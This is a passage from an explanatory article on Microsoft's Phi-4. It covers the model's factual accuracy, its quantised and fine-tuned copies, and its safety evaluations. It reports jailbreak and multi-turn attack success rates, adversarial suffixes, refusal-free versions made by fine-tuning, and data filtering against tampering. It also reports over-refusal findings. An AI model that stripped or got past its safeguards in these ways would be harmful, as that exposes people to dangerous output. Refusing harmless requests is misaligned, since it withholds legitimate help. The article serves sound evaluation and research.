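Microsoft and noneUsername suggested that Phi-4 could look facts up. Abdin and colleagues tested part of this by giving models Wikipedia documents and asking questions about them. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, Phi-4 scored 58.1, against 62.2 for the Qwen model of the same size, 65.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 66.9 for GPT-4o. It also came last of the five models with inputs twice as long.

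A search engine would still help a great deal with a direct question about a by-election. It would help less with the uses phil111 cared about, such as writing a story about a well-known actor or chatting about a film. These require many small facts that nobody has asked for, and the model may not detect that it has one wrong. The researchers accept that search would not remove invented facts completely.

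### Does Phi-4 decline on other tests?

Microsoft used trivia questions both to train Phi-4 to abstain and to measure how well it did so. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark can be used to check abstention on different material. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it does not answer correctly.

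By that definition, the finished Phi-4 has a hallucination rate of about 16% on SimpleQA. Artificial Analysis gives Phi-4 an overall score of 10, based on ten tests that include AA-Omniscience, but readers can't tell from that score how often the model declined to answer.

The test's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and, according to Artificial Analysis, does not penalize a model for declining to answer. On its scale from −100 to 100, a score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. The questions are hard even for the leading models, which scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Still, a small model does not have to guess. MiniCPM5-1B, which is far smaller than Phi-4, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, although a model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question.

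For Phi-4, the main evidence from outside SimpleQA is still phil111's report that it got popular questions wrong without ever declining one. Phi-4 may have learned to identify the kind of question it should decline better than it learned to identify what it doesn't know. It might then try to answer a question about a famous television show because it looks answerable, unlike one about a 1906 by-election, which resembles the obscure trivia it was trained to refuse. phil111 explained the missing refusals in much the same way. Phi-4 fails similarly when it invents biographies for plausible names, even though the bogus questions had trained it to refuse in almost that situation.

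## What did open weights let others do, and what did that mean for safety?

Because Microsoft published Phi-4's weights, others could modify the model to run on cheaper hardware or behave differently. Much of this work was practical, such as shrinking the model or making it easier to train further. But anyone could also train away its safeguards, and Phi-4 later became an example in a debate about how companies can release open weights safely.

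### Smaller copies and a new layout

Phi-4's original files use 16 bits for each parameter, so its 14 billion parameters take up about 28 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards can hold. At 4 bits each, they take up about 7 gigabytes, but the coarser rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate. Daniel and Michael, who make Unsloth, published copies that keep some layers at 16 bits and compress the rest. They say this makes the model much more accurate than compressing every layer, while using 10% more memory.

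They also converted Phi-4 to the layout of Meta's Llama models. In each layer, Phi-4 stores three matrices (called query, key and value) as a single block, while Llama stores them separately. Splitting the block doesn't change the model's answers, but it affects LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

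W′ = W + BA

Matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers (32 in Unsloth's speed test), and B turns those numbers into a correction. When the three matrices form one block, their corrections are all computed from the same 32 numbers. After the split, each matrix has its own A, so its correction can depend on different features of the input. Daniel and Michael say this makes fine-tuning "much more accurate", but they give no comparison. Some of the gain may come from having more numbers to train, which users of the original layout could also get by choosing a larger A.

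With Unsloth, fine-tuning Phi-4 takes less than 15 GB of graphics memory, so it can run on a processor that Google offers free through Colab. Daniel and Michael also report that their software trains Phi-4 twice as fast as the standard tools and with 70% less memory. These figures don't measure the quality of the fine-tuned model.

Some people used these tools to teach Phi-4 to reason at length before answering. One example is *Phi‑4-Thinking (14B)*, which was trained with GRPO, a method that has the model answer each question several times and rewards the better answers. The model card claims "enhanced reasoning output" but gives no scores and doesn't name the training data. It also says the model matches or beats Microsoft's version on leaderboards, but Daniel and Michael had said almost the same about their repaired copy, so those results may not be for the fine-tune. The model card lists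 support for inputs of more than 128,000 tokens on a 24 GB GPU, while Daniel and Michael specify 48 GB.

### Microsoft's safety tests

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, tested Phi-4 for two weeks before its release, posing as both ordinary and hostile users. According to Abdin and colleagues, the team found that Phi-4 behaved much like the Phi-3 models and had strong defences against deliberate attacks. The team also found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with more safety training.

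The team also tried adversarial suffixes, algorithmically generated strings of text that can make a model comply when added to a request. Suffixes found using Phi-3 did not work on Phi-4. This is a fairly easy test for an open model to pass, because an attacker with the weights can run the search on Phi-4 itself.

Microsoft also ran automated tests in which GPT-4o played the user and then graded the replies for harm from 0 to 7. The table shows the share of replies that failed, so lower is better.

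| Test | Phi-3 (14 billion) | Phi-4 | Phi-4's place among eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards) | 0.111 | 0.073 | Best |
| Reproducing books, news, recipes and songs | 0.251 | 0.121 | Best |
| Summarising harmful text | 0.112 | 0.102 | Second best |
| Continuing harmful text | 0.010 | 0.036 | Worst |

A grade of 1 was enough to fail the first two tests, while failing the two on harmful text took a 3. Phi-4 did better than Phi-3 on three of the four tests but was more than three times as likely to fail when asked to continue harmful text. Abdin and colleagues don't say how many conversations they ran, so the difference could partly be chance. The other models were older and mostly smaller, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Microsoft published no comparison on these tests with Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.3, Phi-4's main open rivals on the capability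 benchmarks.

Kornilova thought the report needed more depth on red-teaming and the model's limitations, and noted that it gave few details about the post-training data. Microsoft recommends adding outside safeguards, such as its Azure AI Content Safety service, but someone running Phi-4 at home can leave them out.

### Outside safety tests

Few outside safety tests include Phi-4. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested it and seven other open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to pursue harmful goals over whole conversations, adapting its prompts to each reply. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against five of the models.

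| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Average of all eight | 13.11% | 64.21% |

Phi-4 tied for the best result against single-prompt attacks and came fourth against attacks carried out over a conversation, more than half of which succeeded. Microsoft's researchers had tuned it mainly for single questions, which may explain part of the gap between the two results, but several other models had larger gaps.

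The conversation figures are rough. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether its own attacks had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn that such judgements can be wrong in either direction. They report 499 conversations "across all models". If the eight models split that total equally, Phi-4 had about 62, and its 54% could be off by around 12 points either way. Cisco sells the testing product used in the study, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

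SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco later found the gap between single prompts and conversations in closed models too. Attack success rates rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can also be too cautious. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models, including Phi-4, on about 1,100 harmless requests that looked harmful. They show Phi-4's result in a chart. Even leading models commonly refused such requests, and GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of them.

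### Versions without refusals

As with other popular open models, people soon shared versions of Phi-4 with the refusals removed. Neither Microsoft's safety results nor Cisco's apply to those versions.

Post-training mostly teaches a model when to refuse and leaves its knowledge in place, so further training can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, fine-tuning consistently took no more than several hundred steps to undo even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards too, so a company that adapts Phi-4 to its own documents may make it less safe without meaning to. Microsoft's safety training can still protect people who use the official version, but it can't stop someone determined to remove it.

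### Is gpt-oss really "Phi-5"?

Phi-4 had a small part in the debate about open weights. Commenters in the long Hacker News thread in January 2025 hardly discussed Phi-4's safety. The Phi models came up again in August 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Sean Goedecke suggested that OpenAI had copied Microsoft's approach to training data. He bet that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi work and was by then at OpenAI, had helped build gpt-oss.

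Goedecke believed that models trained this way do well on benchmarks but disappoint in use, and he thought OpenAI would want one anyway for safety reasons. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Some of those people will retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company's name will stay attached to it. If the training text contained nothing harmful, the model should never have learned to behave harmfully. A company that fears a scandal may therefore accept weaker performance in real use, especially if, like OpenAI, it makes its money from closed models.

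Goedecke is right that companies can't recall weights and that people will retrain them. Unofficial copies of Phi-4 were circulating before Microsoft released it, and Hugging Face has since recorded about 761,000 downloads of the official version in one month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also warns that attackers could fine-tune those models and that OpenAI could not revoke access.

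But Phi-4 is a poor example of the next step. Goedecke describes the Phi models as trained "exclusively on synthetic data", which he takes to include hand-picked textbooks, but Phi-4 also learned from ordinary web pages, code and academic papers. Abdin and colleagues describe choosing web pages for quality and reasoning, not removing dangerous subjects, and Microsoft's model card presents safety mainly as a matter of post-training. If carefully chosen text had made Phi-4 less likely to produce harmful material, it should have done well at declining to continue harmful text, but it came last on that test.

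Goedecke gives no measurements of either family of models. He works at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but says he relies only on public information, so his account of how OpenAI trained gpt-oss is a guess.

OpenAI's model card supports part of it. OpenAI filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But it reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model, so the filtering isn't evidence that OpenAI had adopted the Phi method. OpenAI describes the data as text focused on science, programming and general knowledge, but doesn't say how much of it was synthetic.

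Goedecke also pointed to the weak results of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's figures show that the models resemble Phi-4 in knowledge but not in behaviour. The share of questions that OpenAI's models declined to answer is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, base model | 6.8% | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4, finished model | 3.1% | 15.8% | 81.1% |
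| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| o4-mini (closed OpenAI model) | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |

The smaller gpt-oss model answered almost the same share of questions correctly as Phi-4's base model, but it nearly always guessed, while the finished Phi-4 usually declined to answer. OpenAI says it would expect such low scores from smaller models. The scores aren't evidence that synthetic data in particular is the cause.

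Some early reactions fit Goedecke's description. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, judged the gpt-oss models good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for but found that they had very little knowledge of the world. But a user in emschwartz's Hacker News thread about Goedecke's essay, who had found Phi-4 useful at home, was impressed by gpt-oss-20b, which had solved a database question that Phi-4 and several other models had failed to solve. This was one person's test on one question, but it compared the models directly.

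### Does filtering survive fine-tuning?

O'Brien and colleagues tested the safety claim directly, using models they trained from scratch. They wanted to know whether leaving text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data would prevent someone from adding that knowledge later. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, about half as many as Phi-4.

The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training data. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a second model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge.

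The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke those defences but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This supports Goedecke's claim that leaving material out of the training data is safer than teaching a model to refuse, at least for specialised knowledge. The support is weaker for the case he had most in mind, people retraining small models for sexual role-play. Role-play depends more on style and compliance than on rare facts, so a model could probably learn it from a modest amount of new text.

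Filtering also has limits within biology, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a search engine. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also less capable than the best models of their size. Answering test questions is also much easier than carrying out laboratory work.

OpenAI tried a stronger attack on a more capable model. It trained gpt-oss-120b on expert biological data, taught it to comply with harmful requests and gave it web browsing. The retrained model stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level for biological and chemical risk. The test can't show how much the filter helped, because there was no unfiltered copy of the same model for comparison. OpenAI also found that other open models came close to the retrained model on most of the biology tests. The immediate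 danger from a retrained Phi-4 is probably smaller still, since Phi-4 scored 56 on GPQA, compared with 80 for gpt-oss-120b.

### What filtering takes away

Users often object that filtering removes legitimate knowledge along with harmful knowledge. phil111 made this complaint about Phi-4's knowledge of popular culture, and users said much the same about gpt-oss. Others in the discussion of Goedecke's essay didn't mind. One thought it sensible to leave out facts that soon go out of date and let the model look them up. Another argued that businesses prefer a cautious model, even a less useful one, to a support chatbot that insults customers.

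How much a model is weakened depends on how much a developer leaves out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed only a narrow subject and saw little effect on the model's other abilities, which suggests that a company can get this kind of protection without making the model weaker in general.

But their check on harmless biology covered only high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. The model could therefore lose knowledge useful to a virology student without the loss showing up in the results. Giving the model a textbook chapter would help the student, but someone else could use the same method to supply the dangerous information that the filter had kept out.
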